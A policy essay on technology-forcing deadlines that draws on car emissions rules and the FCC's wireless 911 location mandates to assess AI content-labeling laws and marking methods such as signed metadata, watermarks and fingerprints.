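# Technology-forcing deadlines and AI labeling rules: what the telecom record suggests

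## What a technology-forcing deadline is, and what AI labeling rules demand

A technology-forcing rule legally requires an industry to meet, by a set date, a standard that its current products or practices do not meet. Governments have used such rules to get cleaner cars, airbags, and mobile phones that emergency dispatchers can locate. Since 2022, several governments, including China, the European Union and California, have applied this kind of rule to artificial intelligence. Their laws require companies to mark the images, audio, video and sometimes text that AI produces, so that people or software can recognize them as AI-generated. These laws also set deadlines, and most of the industry did not meet the standard when lawmakers wrote it. The public benefit of such a law depends a good deal on what happens when the deadline arrives and companies aren't ready. United States telecom regulators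 have dealt with that situation for several decades, sometimes with embarrassing results.

### Forcing and spreading

Scholars often define technology forcing more narrowly. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes it as a strategy in which a regulator mandates a standard that existing technology cannot meet. In practice, people also use the term for rules that make companies install technology that is already available. The wider definition covers both, and AI labeling involves a mixture of the two.

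The usual alternative is a rule that requires the best available technology, under which the regulator orders everyone to match what the best performers already do. Hart (2018) writes in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation* that such rules can spread the state of the art without improving it, as happened with 1990s limits on water pollution from chlorine in paper-making. This happens because a firm that invents a better control generally earns nothing extra for it, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. A technology-forcing rule sets a target that even the best performer does not yet meet. It can name a level of performance and leave the method open, or name a promising technology that nobody has finished developing.

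### The cars of 1975

The founding example is the Clean Air Act. On the last day of 1970, Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by model year 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. By the spring of 1972, carmakers and their suppliers had data from about 500 test vehicles. One had met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits, but not over the full 50,000 miles. The Act allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits once, for one year, if companies had tried in good faith and the technology was not available.

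In May 1972, William Ruckelshaus, the agency's head, refused a one-year suspension of the deadline. Four manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). He then granted the suspension, on terms that appear in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). Nationally, he set looser interim limits, but in California, about a tenth of the market, he set limits strict enough that every new passenger car would need a catalytic converter (a device that turns exhaust pollutants into harmless gases). He feared parts shortages and assembly defects if the industry fitted converters to all its new cars at once.

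*Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) records that Congress then delayed the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to model year 1977, that the EPA delayed them another year in 1975, and that Congress rewrote the schedule again in 1977.

| Pollutant | 1970 law: limit and model year | After the 1977 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile, 1975 | 0.41 grams per mile, 1980 |
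| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile, 1975 | 3.4 grams per mile, 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile, 1976 | 1.0 gram per mile, 1981 |

The law failed to get cars to meet its standards on time, but General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75 percent and Ford on 70 percent. In 1976 Volvo presented California with cars that averaged 0.20, 2.8 and 0.17 grams per mile, within all the original limits, though critics objected that California's test was easier than the federal one. According to the EPA's *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981.

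The airbag mandate went worse. The Department of Transportation issued it in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the difference, since neither complexity nor cost does. In an earlier paper, which Lee and colleagues summarize, they also argue that the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to grant delays, while the auto safety agency could postpone its own rule. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a black box and ignores how carmakers and suppliers had to develop it together. Two cases are too few to settle that dispute. The contrast between the agencies is also less sharp than it seems, because in 1974 Congress allowed the EPA to grant a second one-year suspension, and the agency did so within about a year.

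### Why companies may not believe the date

A company that looks only at money complies when

p × F > C

where p is the chance that it will pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and C is the cost of complying. If compliance costs $200 million and the penalty is $1 billion, any chance above one in five is enough. The obvious advice to a legislature is to raise F.

The probability p that a penalty is imposed depends on its size F. When a whole industry misses the date, the regulator has to decide whether to penalize all of it at once, which would also hurt workers and customers. In 1973 the EPA could in theory shut down any carmaker whose 1975 models failed. The D.C. Circuit observed that about one American job in seven depended on car production and that the power "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, had told colleagues that he expected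 Congress to step in if a shutdown were near. So F was about as large as a penalty can be, and p was close to zero. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a law-review commentary, argues more generally that when government over-regulates, firms "can count upon somebody stepping in". Economists call this a commitment problem, because the regulator would like to promise a punishment that it will not want to carry out when the time comes.

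A company that prepares early also risks losing out if the standard is relaxed. The court thought Ford was ahead of General Motors, and that if any of the big three missed the standard, the agency would probably relax it to the laggard's level. Ford would then have tooled up for a limit that no longer applied, and would be selling cars that drove worse than its rivals'. Let q be the chance of relief and D the leader's loss if relief comes (the notation is not the court's). The condition for complying becomes p × F > C + q × D. A rumor of an extension raises q and lowers p, and both changes weaken the incentive to comply.

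*Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh, Michie and colleagues, 2008) relays Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that regulators would enforce the act, while General Motors and Ford invested heavily. The claim about Chrysler's motive is a tentative inference.

The economist Puller gives a reason for less pessimism. In an industry with a few large competitors, a firm can gain by innovating if a strict standard then raises its rivals' costs, so companies may innovate even when the regulator cannot commit to anything in advance. General Motors' behavior partly fits this account. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, while General Motors testified that converters were ready for its 1975 cars. It had its own reasons for supporting converters. They would improve its fleet's terrible mileage, and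 one observer estimated that it had spent around $215 million on them. Dexter also describes a Honda engine that the EPA certified in December 1972 as meeting the original 1975 limits without a converter. Once one company has complied, the regulator can punish the others without stopping all car sales, so p rises for those companies.

### When relief corrects a mistake

To set a deadline, regulators must also forecast what industry can achieve, and they do so with poor information. Hart notes that firms know more than any agency about their own processes and costs. Hart's example of overreach is California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule, which the state scaled back when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. In the emissions case, the government was partly responsible for its own lack of information. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, explains that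 a 1969 consent decree (a settlement in which companies accept new duties to end a legal case) barred carmakers from sharing emissions research, which left an "information vacuum" just as the EPA had to judge what was feasible.

The agency filled the gap with a formula that multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to predict its emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford it used factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A hypothetical car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would pass with a predicted 0.24 grams under the EPA's factor, but would emit 0.75 grams under the Academy's, nearly double the limit. The judges complained that the agency never explained why there should be no deterioration, and doubts about its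 method were a main reason they sent the case back.

An EPA official, George Allen, defended strictness by arguing that the government can relax a standard that proves too hard but can't easily revive one it suspended by mistake. The court thought wrongly refusing a suspension was the worse error, because relaxing the standard later would penalize companies that had prepared to meet it. It also defended relief in principle, quoting *WAIT Radio v. FCC*, an earlier case involving the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator: "The limited safety valve permits a more rigorous adherence to an effective regulation." On this view, a suspension doesn't prove that the deadline failed. A better test is what the regulator got in exchange, and in 1973 Ruckelshaus got catalytic converters on California's cars.

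### Time, strictness, coverage

Slippage is the gap between what a rule first required and what it delivered. The car limits slipped in timing, strictness, and coverage. The hydrocarbon limit due on 1975 cars did not apply until the 1980 models. The nitrogen oxide limit was loosened from 0.4 to 1.0 gram per mile. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress had meant the limits for passenger cars, which exempted light trucks from the 1975 limits.

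Lost time is the easiest loss to see, and it takes several legal forms. A waiver excuses a named company, often on conditions. An extension gives a later date to everyone or to a whole class of companies. A grace period keeps the start date but spares some companies from compliance or fines for a while after it. Lost coverage gets less notice because the headline date and number don't change.

### How AI marks work

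AI labeling laws divide the work between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the people or platforms that use the system or spread its output. Typically the provider must add a machine-readable mark, which software can detect, and someone closer to the audience must show a notice that people can see or hear. Companies can choose from a handful of methods.

Signed metadata is information about a file's origin that is attached to the file. The main standard is C2PA, named for the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and marketed as Content Credentials. The AI tool writes a statement such as "a generative model made this image". It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the image changes, and signs the statement and hash with a private key. Anyone can check who signed them and whether the image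 has changed since. The weakness is that the statement is stored alongside the image data, so it is lost when software rewrites the file without copying it, often without anyone intending to deceive.

A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. In an image, the generator shifts pixel values in a pattern too faint to see, and a detector looks for the pattern. In text, the signal is in the choice of words. Google's SynthID-Text gives each candidate next word a pseudo-random score, computed from a secret key and the preceding words, and makes the model more likely to choose words with high scores. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 and watermarked text slightly more, so detection is more reliable on long passages than on short ones.

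*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) tested this method on five prompts, using an open-source toolkit and one of Google's public models, with a detection threshold of 0.52. Four of the five original outputs passed, the best at 0.5267. Another AI model then paraphrased and summarized each output, and all ten rewrites scored below the threshold. Five prompts are too few, and the original scores too close to the threshold, to show much about how often rewriting defeats the mark in general use. Still, rewriting would be expected to weaken the mark, since it replaces the words that carried the signal.

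Fingerprinting leaves the file unchanged, so there is no mark to remove. The provider computes a compact description of each output, stores it, and later checks unknown files against the stored descriptions. Only someone with access to the database can check a file, and the provider has to keep a record derived from everything its users made. Visible labels are simpler. They can be words or a symbol in the picture, a spoken notice, or a tag that a platform displays next to a post.

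| Method | Exact copy | Compression by a platform | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Survives | Lost, unless the platform preserves or re-signs it | Lost |
| Image watermark | Survives | Usually survives if compression is moderate | Often survives; cropping and scaling weaken it |
| Text watermark | Survives | Unaffected | Survives if someone transcribes the words exactly |
| Fingerprint | Still matches | Usually still matches | Often still matches; heavy edits break the match |
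| Label inside the content | Survives | Survives | Survives unless someone crops it out |
| Label beside the content | Lost on download | Depends on the platform | Survives only if it is in the frame |

A detection tool is a public service that checks whether a file carries a given provider's mark, so it can find only marks that remain in the file. Companies can combine methods, for instance by using a watermark that points to a stored copy of the file's metadata in case the original is lost. If the tool is open to everyone, a forger can repeatedly edit a file and check it until the tool no longer detects the mark. If access is restricted, outsiders depend on the provider. Nemecek and colleagues point out that detecting SynthID-Text requires the configuration that the provider used to generate the text.

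### What the AI laws force

Most of these methods existed when the European Union and California adopted their AI labeling statutes in 2024. Visible labels require no new technology. YouTube had matched uploads against stored fingerprints since 2007, the C2PA group published its first specification in 2022, and Google began to watermark AI images in 2023. But nobody had a text watermark that reliably survived rewriting, or a detector that could read every provider's marks. There was also no standard test for how much damage a mark should withstand.

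The statutes do require more than existing technology could deliver. California's requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and the EU's AI Act requires marks that are reliable, interoperable, effective and robust. But both qualify these requirements by technical feasibility, and neither sets a numerical threshold. The 1970 limit of 0.41 grams per mile applied whether or not anyone could meet it, and relief required a separate, public decision. The AI statutes build some of the relief into the standard, which makes them more like a best-available-technology rule. The lack of an agreed test also lowers p, even before politics plays a role, because a regulator will struggle to show that a weak mark breaks the law.

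The AI rules force invention mainly in robust text marks and in detection across providers. Elsewhere they force companies to adopt existing techniques and coordinate. Adoption alone still raises the early mover's problem. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company that marks its output first risks losing users to competitors that offer unmarked output.

Telecom is a better guide than cars to the coordination that AI labeling requires. Apart from needing unleaded gasoline, a carmaker could meet the emission limits by itself. An AI company's mark has to pass through editing software, messaging apps and social platforms that belong to other firms, and any of them can drop it. A phone call likewise crosses several companies' networks, and information that one carrier attaches to it reaches the other end only if the carriers in between pass it on. The comparison is imperfect because phone companies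 are a known set of firms under one regulator, whereas a person who runs a downloadable AI model at home can often switch the watermark off.

The telecom cases are the location of wireless 911 callers, cable boxes that customers could buy, two mandates for television sets, and caller ID authentication. They were chosen for contrast, since some of their deadlines held and others slipped for years. The AI cases were also chosen for contrast. Neither group is a random sample, so the share of successes can't be used to estimate how often such deadlines work.

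## Locating wireless 911 callers, 1996 to today

A landline call to 911 comes with an address, because the phone company knows where the wire ends. A mobile call does not, and in the mid-1990s a dispatcher who answered one often knew only what the caller could say. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered wireless carriers to locate these callers automatically, and thirty years later it is still amending the order. The disputes were about callers outdoors until about 2010, and since 2015 they have mostly been about callers inside buildings.

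### Meters and percentages

The 1996 rules had two phases. In Phase I, a carrier had to give the local 911 center the caller's number and the location of the cell site that picked up the call. That narrows a search only to the area around one antenna, which in the countryside can be many square miles. In Phase II, starting on October 1, 2001, the carrier had to supply latitude and longitude accurate to within 125 meters. According to the FCC's *Revision of the Commission’s Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911* (2000), that date came from a five-year schedule proposed jointly by public safety groups and CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. The FCC still thought the schedule ambitious, because carriers, equipment makers and 911 centers had yet to develop and test the technology.

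The 125-meter figure was a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error across calls. Suppose a carrier misplaces nine callers by 50 meters each and a tenth caller by 350 meters. The root mean square is about 120 meters, so the carrier passes, even though rescuers would start looking 350 meters from the tenth caller. In 1999 the FCC switched to a pair of thresholds, one for 67 percent of calls and a looser one for 95 percent. The same carrier would now fail, because even the loosest limit in the new rules required 95 percent of calls to be within 300 meters, and only 90 percent of its calls are.

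The 1999 rules also set different standards for two ways of locating a phone. In a network-based system, equipment at several cell sites measures the phone's signal and a computer calculates its position. This works with any phone. In a handset-based system, the phone does much of the locating itself, usually with a GPS receiver, so customers with older phones can't be located this way until they replace them. The FCC required handset-based systems to be more accurate and gave carriers using them more time to cover all their customers.

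| | Network-based | Handset-based |
|---|---|---|
| 67 percent of calls | within 100 meters | within 50 meters |
| 95 percent of calls | within 300 meters | within 150 meters |
| Phones covered | all | only new or upgraded ones |
| Pace | half of callers within 6 months of a 911 center's request, all within 18 | rising share of new phones, then nearly all phones in use |

A carrier had to deliver Phase II data only to a 911 center that asked for it and could use it. Many centers could not use it, and carriers later cited this as a reason for delay.

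### A schedule for each carrier

The phone makers Nokia and Motorola were the first to petition the FCC for relief. In May 2000, they and Ericsson proposed that carriers start selling location-capable phones in April 2002 and reach 100 percent of new phones in April 2005. SnapTrack, a company that made location technology, initially agreed that carriers needed some extra time. After the chipmaker Qualcomm bought SnapTrack, SnapTrack told the FCC that the technology was available and that only very minor changes were necessary. SnapTrack stood to gain from a strict schedule, as the phone makers did from a loose one, but its testimony meant that the FCC did not have to rely on the phone makers alone to judge what was possible.

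In August 2000 the FCC gave the phone makers part of what they wanted. It kept October 1, 2001 as the start of Phase II, but postponed the first sales of capable phones from March to October 2001 and gave carriers an extra year, until the end of 2005, to get those phones to their existing customers. In return, it made the final requirement easier to enforce by replacing "reasonable efforts" toward 100 percent of phones in use with a flat 95 percent.

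The same order set out when the FCC would waive Phase II requirements. A request had to be narrow and well defined and show "a clear path to full compliance". The carrier had to come as close to compliance as it could, and document which solutions it had considered and why none would work. It could not put off a solution that was available and feasible. The FCC applied this test to three requests at once. It refused to let Sprint use a hybrid system and rejected US Cellular's request to postpone all Phase II deadlines for rural carriers until capable phones were widely available. It granted VoiceStream, which later became T-Mobile, a waiver to use a hybrid called E-OTD, because that might be the only system available soon for GSM, VoiceStream's type of network. VoiceStream had to offer at least a rough location (within 1,000 meters for 67 percent of calls) by the end of 2001, and phones it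 activated from October 2003 had to meet the full handset standard.

The biggest carriers then asked for waivers. Verizon Wireless had told the FCC in November 2000 that it would use a network-based system. In late July 2001, less than ten weeks before the October 1 deadline, it reported that no network technology would be ready in time and asked to use a handset-based system instead, on a later schedule. On October 2, the FCC approved most of this plan in *Request for Waiver by Verizon Wireless* (2001). It issued companion orders for AT&T Wireless, Cingular, Nextel and Sprint. The approved plans applied to carriers with more than 75 percent of American wireless subscribers. Commissioner Michael Copps dissented.

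| Milestone | General rule | Verizon's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First sales of capable phones | October 1, 2001 | December 31, 2001 |
| 25 percent of new phones | December 31, 2001 | July 31, 2002 |
| 50 percent of new phones | June 30, 2002 | March 31, 2003 |
| 100 percent of new phones | December 31, 2002 | December 31, 2003 |
| 95 percent of all phones in use | December 31, 2005 | December 31, 2005 |

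Verizon's plan let it miss interim deadlines by up to a year but kept the final one, a trade-off that serves the public only if the regulator enforces the final deadline. The FCC tried to ensure this by requiring carriers to file quarterly reports backed by an affidavit, giving each milestone the force of a rule, and refusing to accept a supplier's delay as an excuse. Several carriers objected that this amounted to strict liability for things outside their control. The FCC replied in *Revision of the Commission's Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911* (October 2003) that carriers could still ask for more time, and that it had just given some to Sprint, which had documented its efforts. But it said carriers should need fewer waivers now that location technology was on the market and suppliers were competing for such large customers.

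Some carriers launched systems early. Sprint introduced a handset-based system in Rhode Island in the fall of 2001, and Verizon introduced network-based ones in a few counties in Illinois and Indiana. Smaller carriers, which have less influence over suppliers, got an extension in July 2002 that moved their start date to March or September 2003, depending on their size.

### Decrees with a price list

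In October 2001 the FCC had also sent the cases of AT&T Wireless and Cingular to its Enforcement Bureau. Both companies signed consent decrees in 2002 for their older networks, which used the TDMA standard. They agreed to pay the Treasury, and possibly more if they fell behind an agreed timetable. AT&T Wireless signed another decree for its GSM network.

Cingular and T-Mobile had chosen E-OTD for their GSM networks, but both abandoned it. In December 2002 the FCC's staff dismissed their requests for a new schedule and referred them to the Enforcement Bureau. The two companies settled the following summer. The FCC's *Cingular Wireless LLC* (2003) and *T-Mobile USA, Inc* (2003) give the terms. Months in the table are counted from the release of each decree.

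| | Cingular, June 2003 | T-Mobile, July 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at signing | $675,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 1,000 cell sites equipped | 4 months | 9 months |
| 2,000 sites | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4,000 sites, with live service at 2,000 | 9 months | 13 months |
| 6,000 sites | 15 months | 16 months |
| 8,000 sites | 21 months | 19 months |
| First missed milestone | $337,500 | $450,000 |
| Second | $675,000 | $900,000 |
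| Each one after that | $1,350,000 | $1,800,000 |

(Cingular owed the last two milestones, and T-Mobile the last one, only if 911 centers had requests that had been waiting for more than six months.)

Cingular would have owed about $5.1 million for missing all five milestones, and T-Mobile $6.75 million. These sums were small for national carriers, but the decrees made carriers more likely to have to pay. A carrier that missed a milestone owed the money within 30 days unless the FCC was still considering a request to change the date, and the carrier had given up its right to challenge the decree in court. This helped solve the commitment problem, since the FCC did not have to muster the will to impose a new penalty each time.

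The milestones were also easy to check because cell sites can be counted. Each carrier had to list every pending request from a 911 center, explain long delays, and send this information to three groups representing 911 officials, including the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO) and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). The FCC promised to post it on its website. A 911 center could then compare the carrier's report with what appeared on its own screens.

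All this delayed service. Under the general rule, a carrier with a network-based system had to serve a 911 center completely within 18 months of the center's request, or by October 1, 2002 if that came later. T-Mobile's decree gave it until May 2005, 22 months from July 2003, to meet requests that had arrived by April 2003. A center that asked in early 2001 could therefore wait more than two and a half years longer than the rule allowed. T-Mobile also had to meet looser accuracy limits after it switched to a network-based system. The limits had been 50 and 150 meters for new phones from October 2003, and they became 100 and 300 meters but covered old phones too.

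### Customers who liked their old phones

Handset-based carriers had to get their customers to buy new phones, a different problem that engineers could not solve. In June 2005 CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association asked the FCC to suspend the 95 percent target, due that December, and predicted that most of the carriers it applied to would miss it. They argued that customers saw no reason to switch, because most 911 centers could not yet use the data, and that some rural customers preferred old analog phones, which transmitted at higher power and reached farther. As a fallback, they asked for a way for carriers to qualify for more time, for example by showing that they had reached 85 percent.

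APCO called a suspension "tantamount to a repeal". NENA found no link between a 911 center's readiness and how many local customers had phones that could be located. A Kansas 911 association said its members had seen no effort by carriers to tell customers they needed to upgrade.

The FCC sided with them in *Joint Petition of CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association* (2007). It pointed out that in 1999 it had already told carriers not to wait for customers to replace their phones on their own, and had suggested rebates, trade-ins and lower rates. It rejected the 85 percent proposal because that would in effect rewrite the rule. It also argued that a general suspension would be unfair to carriers that had made the effort and met the deadline. This is the early mover's loss from the car cases, here raised by the regulator.

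The FCC adopted this firm answer in May 2006, four months after the deadline, and released it in January 2007. Some carriers had evidently met the target. In August 2007, the FCC proposed fines for three that had not: Sprint Nextel, Alltel and U.S. Cellular. The largest fine was a little over $1.3 million. The smallest carriers could get waivers more easily, because in December 2004 Congress had ordered the FCC to rule on their requests within 100 days and to grant them where strict enforcement would leave consumers with less access to emergency services.

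### The same figure, measured somewhere else

All of this left open what "67 percent of calls within 100 meters" meant. 67 percent of which calls?

Suppose a carrier has 900 calls in a city and 100 in a rural county, and locates 80 percent of the city calls within 100 meters but only 10 percent of the rural ones. Across its whole network, that's 730 of 1,000 calls, or 73 percent, and the carrier passes. Measured county by county, it fails badly in the rural county, where a sheriff's deputy may have to search a forest. The 2003 decrees allowed Cingular and T-Mobile to report network-wide figures, from tests that could cover either the area of one 911 center or a carrier's entire coverage in a metropolitan area.

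In October 2004 APCO asked the FCC to require compliance within the area of each 911 center. The FCC adopted this requirement in November 2007, with annual steps and a final deadline of September 11, 2012. Large and small carriers asked for a stay, and the D.C. Circuit stayed the order in March 2008. That summer APCO and NENA offered to accept measurement by county. The FCC asked the court to send the case back, and the two groups worked out new figures with Verizon, Sprint and AT&T. In November 2008 the FCC made those terms a condition of approving Verizon's purchase of Alltel and a deal between Sprint and Clearwire. The conditions bound two of the largest carriers almost two years before the general rule came out.

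That rule was the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2010). Carriers could measure accuracy by county or by 911 center area, but could no longer average over wide regions. Handset-based systems still had to locate 67 percent of calls within 50 meters. The share they had to locate within 150 meters fell from 95 percent to 80 percent, rising to 90 percent after eight years. The FCC acknowledged that this relaxed the requirement.

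Whether the new rule was weaker overall depends on the carrier. A carrier that locates 98 percent of its city calls and 70 percent of its rural calls within 150 meters, with nine in ten calls coming from the city, averages just over 95 percent. It passes the old test and fails the new one. A carrier that locates 85 percent of calls within 150 meters everywhere fails the old test and passes the new one, at least for the first eight years. Rural callers are probably better off with the second carrier, and the 911 groups evidently thought the trade was worth making.

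Rural carriers protested that county-level accuracy would cost too much, but the FCC noted that none had quantified the cost. It let handset-based carriers exclude up to 15 percent of counties from the 150-meter limit because heavy forest blocks satellite signals. Verizon wanted to be able to exclude counties for any reason, and US Cellular complained that nobody had explained the 15 percent figure. APCO and NENA feared that a looser exclusion would let carriers drop large metropolitan counties. The FCC kept the exclusion to heavily forested counties and made carriers file a list of those they left out, so the public could at least see the reduction in coverage. A single paragraph of the order created a much larger gap by applying the standards only to outdoor measurements.

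### Indoors, on a plan the carriers helped write

By 2015 most wireless calls started indoors, and most 911 calls came from wireless phones. Satellite signals are weak inside buildings, and firefighters can't tell from a horizontal position which of thirty floors to climb to.

In February 2014 the FCC proposed indoor location standards and invited the industry and public safety groups to suggest alternatives. That November APCO, NENA and the four national carriers filed a joint plan, which they called the Roadmap. They strengthened it in January 2015, after some commenters criticized it and FCC staff raised concerns. In *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2015), the FCC adopted the plan's overall timelines and added some "backstop" requirements.

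For horizontal position, carriers had to locate callers within 50 meters or supply a "dispatchable location", meaning a street address plus details such as the apartment number. The requirement applied to 40 percent of wireless 911 calls within two years, 50 percent within three, 70 percent within five and 80 percent within six. The FCC would judge compliance from live 911 calls in and around six cities, so indoor calls would now count. For vertical position, the national carriers had until April 3, 2021 to offer either dispatchable location or a height measurement in the 25 largest markets, and until April 3, 2023 to do so in the 50 largest.

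Letting the carriers help write the plan made it hard for them to call its schedule impossible later. It also meant that the plan depended on their preferred technology, a national database of Wi-Fi hotspots and beacons with known addresses. A phone that detected a listed hotspot would be assigned that hotspot's address. According to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025), a proposal for further rules, the carriers shut the database project down in February 2020, citing trouble with testing and a lack of outside participation. This left them without the method 911 officials preferred 14 months before the deadline, and they had to rely on measuring height.

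### Three meters

Height measurement relies heavily on air pressure, which falls as you go up. The system compares the phone's barometer reading with a reference reading for the area. Near sea level, a three-meter change in height changes the pressure by less than 0.05 percent. A sensor that reads one hectopascal too high (normal pressure is about 1,013) places the caller about eight meters too low, or two to three floors. Most of the problem is therefore calibrating millions of cheap phone sensors.

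In August 2018, CTIA proposed a vertical accuracy standard of plus or minus 5 meters for 80 percent of calls, based on industry tests. Both suppliers whose test results appear in RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?* already met that standard. For 80 percent of calls, NextNav was within 1.8 meters and Polaris within 4.8, and according to the test report, Polaris could probably do much better with improved calibration. In late 2019, the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* instead set a standard of 3 meters, about one story, for 80 percent of indoor calls, but only for phones equipped to measure height. CTIA wanted more testing before anyone committed to 3 meters.

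So the FCC had set a target beyond the weaker performer but within reach of the best, as the theory of technology forcing recommends. At first it also refused to relax that target. In July 2020 it rejected proposals by AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon to weaken the standard or move the dates, and it required nationwide coverage by April 2025. CTIA petitioned again, arguing that the pandemic made it impossible to test whether the systems worked, and the FCC rejected that petition in January 2021.

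### Seven days or twelve months

The pandemic argument had some merit. The tests require people to walk through other people's buildings, and CTIA postponed the industry's next round, which had been scheduled for September 2020. In February 2021, less than two months before the deadline, the three carriers asked for waivers that would give them another 18 months.

The Enforcement Bureau opened an inquiry, and in June 2021 it signed consent decrees with all three carriers. Each paid $100,000, had to immediately start sending 911 centers nationwide whatever vertical location data it had, and promised specific tests and regular reports. In return, each got until April 3, 2022 to meet the 3-meter standard.

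In its press release, the FCC called the decrees a life-saving commitment and promised vertical location data nationwide within seven days. The record also supports reading them as lenient. In July 2020 the FCC had refused to move the deadline, and in January 2021 it had refused to reconsider. Five months later its Enforcement Bureau gave the carriers two-thirds of the extra time they wanted, and each of them paid less than a tenth of what T-Mobile had paid in 2003.

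The strongest argument for the decrees is that they produced height data quickly. If three carriers could start sending it nationwide within seven days, they probably could have sent it earlier and lacked only proof of its accuracy. A 911 center may well prefer a rough figure now to a certified one later, and the FCC got the rough figure by giving up a deadline that had already passed. The main argument against the decrees is that they may not deter delay. In January 2023 DISH began offering a new 5G calling service in two of the 25 largest markets without any vertical location data, and it went on to launch in others. It certified compliance in April 2024 and settled that November, paying $100,000. A company planning a launch could reasonably treat that sum as the cost of complying late.

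The new deadline more or less held. The industry ran its tests from December 2021 to May 2022, and on June 2 the three carriers certified that they had met the standard as of April 3. They asked the FCC to keep the summary of the results confidential, so outsiders had little way to check this.

### What reaches the dispatcher now

In March 2025 the FCC found that horizontal location had improved a lot. One reason is that Google and Apple built emergency location services into their operating systems that combine satellites, Wi-Fi and the phone's own sensors. The three national carriers used such methods for 17 percent of their wireless 911 calls in 2017 and 80 percent in 2022, according to their combined data.

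It is hard to say how much the deadlines contributed to this. The FCC attributes significant improvements to its 2015 rules, but those rules applied to carriers, not to Apple or Google, and both companies had commercial reasons to make phones locate themselves accurately. Apple launched its service in 2015, the year the FCC adopted the rules. The rules did give carriers a reason to pass the phone's estimate on to 911 centers, a step with no obvious commercial payoff.

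Vertical location data is less useful. The FCC found that it is often too imprecise to act on, or arrives in a form that dispatchers can't use. The rules require carriers to report height above the mathematical model of the Earth's surface that GPS uses. If the screen shows 1,612 meters and the ground at that spot is at 1,600 meters, the caller is 12 meters up, around the fifth floor, but a dispatcher who doesn't know the ground height can't tell. In 2019, the FCC left this conversion to others, and APCO reports that few 911 centers have the resources even to explore it. Since January 2022, carriers have had to provide dispatchable location wherever technically feasible, but it comes with very few calls.

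The 2025 proposal would require carriers to calculate height above ground and send it too. The FCC also asked whether to require an estimated floor number. Replies were due in July 2025. APCO's *Improving 9-1-1 Services*, a page with entries through September 2026, lists no APCO filing on location accuracy after its June 2025 comment. The FCC's new 911 rules in 2026 instead covered next-generation 911 networks, and a notice set August 10 as their effective date (FCC, 2026). *Why 911 can’t always find you when you call*, a consumer column, reported that 23 million 911 calls a year had been reaching the wrong dispatch center and that a federal fix that had just taken effect still had gaps (Komando, 2026). NextNav, which did best in the 2018 height tests, now has a proposal before the FCC for tracking first responders. *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue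 Review* reported on November 30 that a major fire service organization that had opposed the proposal now wants the FCC to keep testing it (Keith, 2026).

### How late, and what kept the carriers moving

| Duty | First due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II location on request | October 1, 2001 | A few launches in late 2001; T-Mobile had until May 2005 to clear its older requests |
| Capable phones for nearly all customers of handset-based carriers | December 31, 2004 | The FCC moved the date by a year, and the industry expected most of these carriers to miss it anyway |
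| Accuracy within each 911 center's area | September 11, 2012 | Carriers got a choice of county or center, an eight-year phase-in and a lower 150-meter share |
| Height within 3 meters in the 25 largest markets | April 3, 2021 | Three carriers certified compliance as of April 3, 2022; 911 centers often can't use the data |

The delays ranged from one year to several, and nearly every requirement became somewhat less strict or covered less. Still, American carriers now locate most callers far better than they did in 2001, and none of the extensions led to a repeal, though the size of the penalties can't explain either result.

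One reason is that APCO kept complaining. It asked for local measurement in 2004, fought the suspension in 2005, and made about twenty filings on location accuracy in 2019 and 2020, while the FCC was settling the vertical standard. Its members answer the calls, so they notice when the data is missing, and they have no commercial interest in a later deadline. But APCO also compromised. It accepted county-level measurement in 2008, co-signed the Roadmap in 2014, and was partly responsible for the bet on the hotspot database.

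Milestones that set a specific number for a single company also helped. Once Cingular had to equip 2,000 cell sites by a certain day, it could no longer blame an industry-wide failure, and the FCC could penalize it without affecting anyone else's service.

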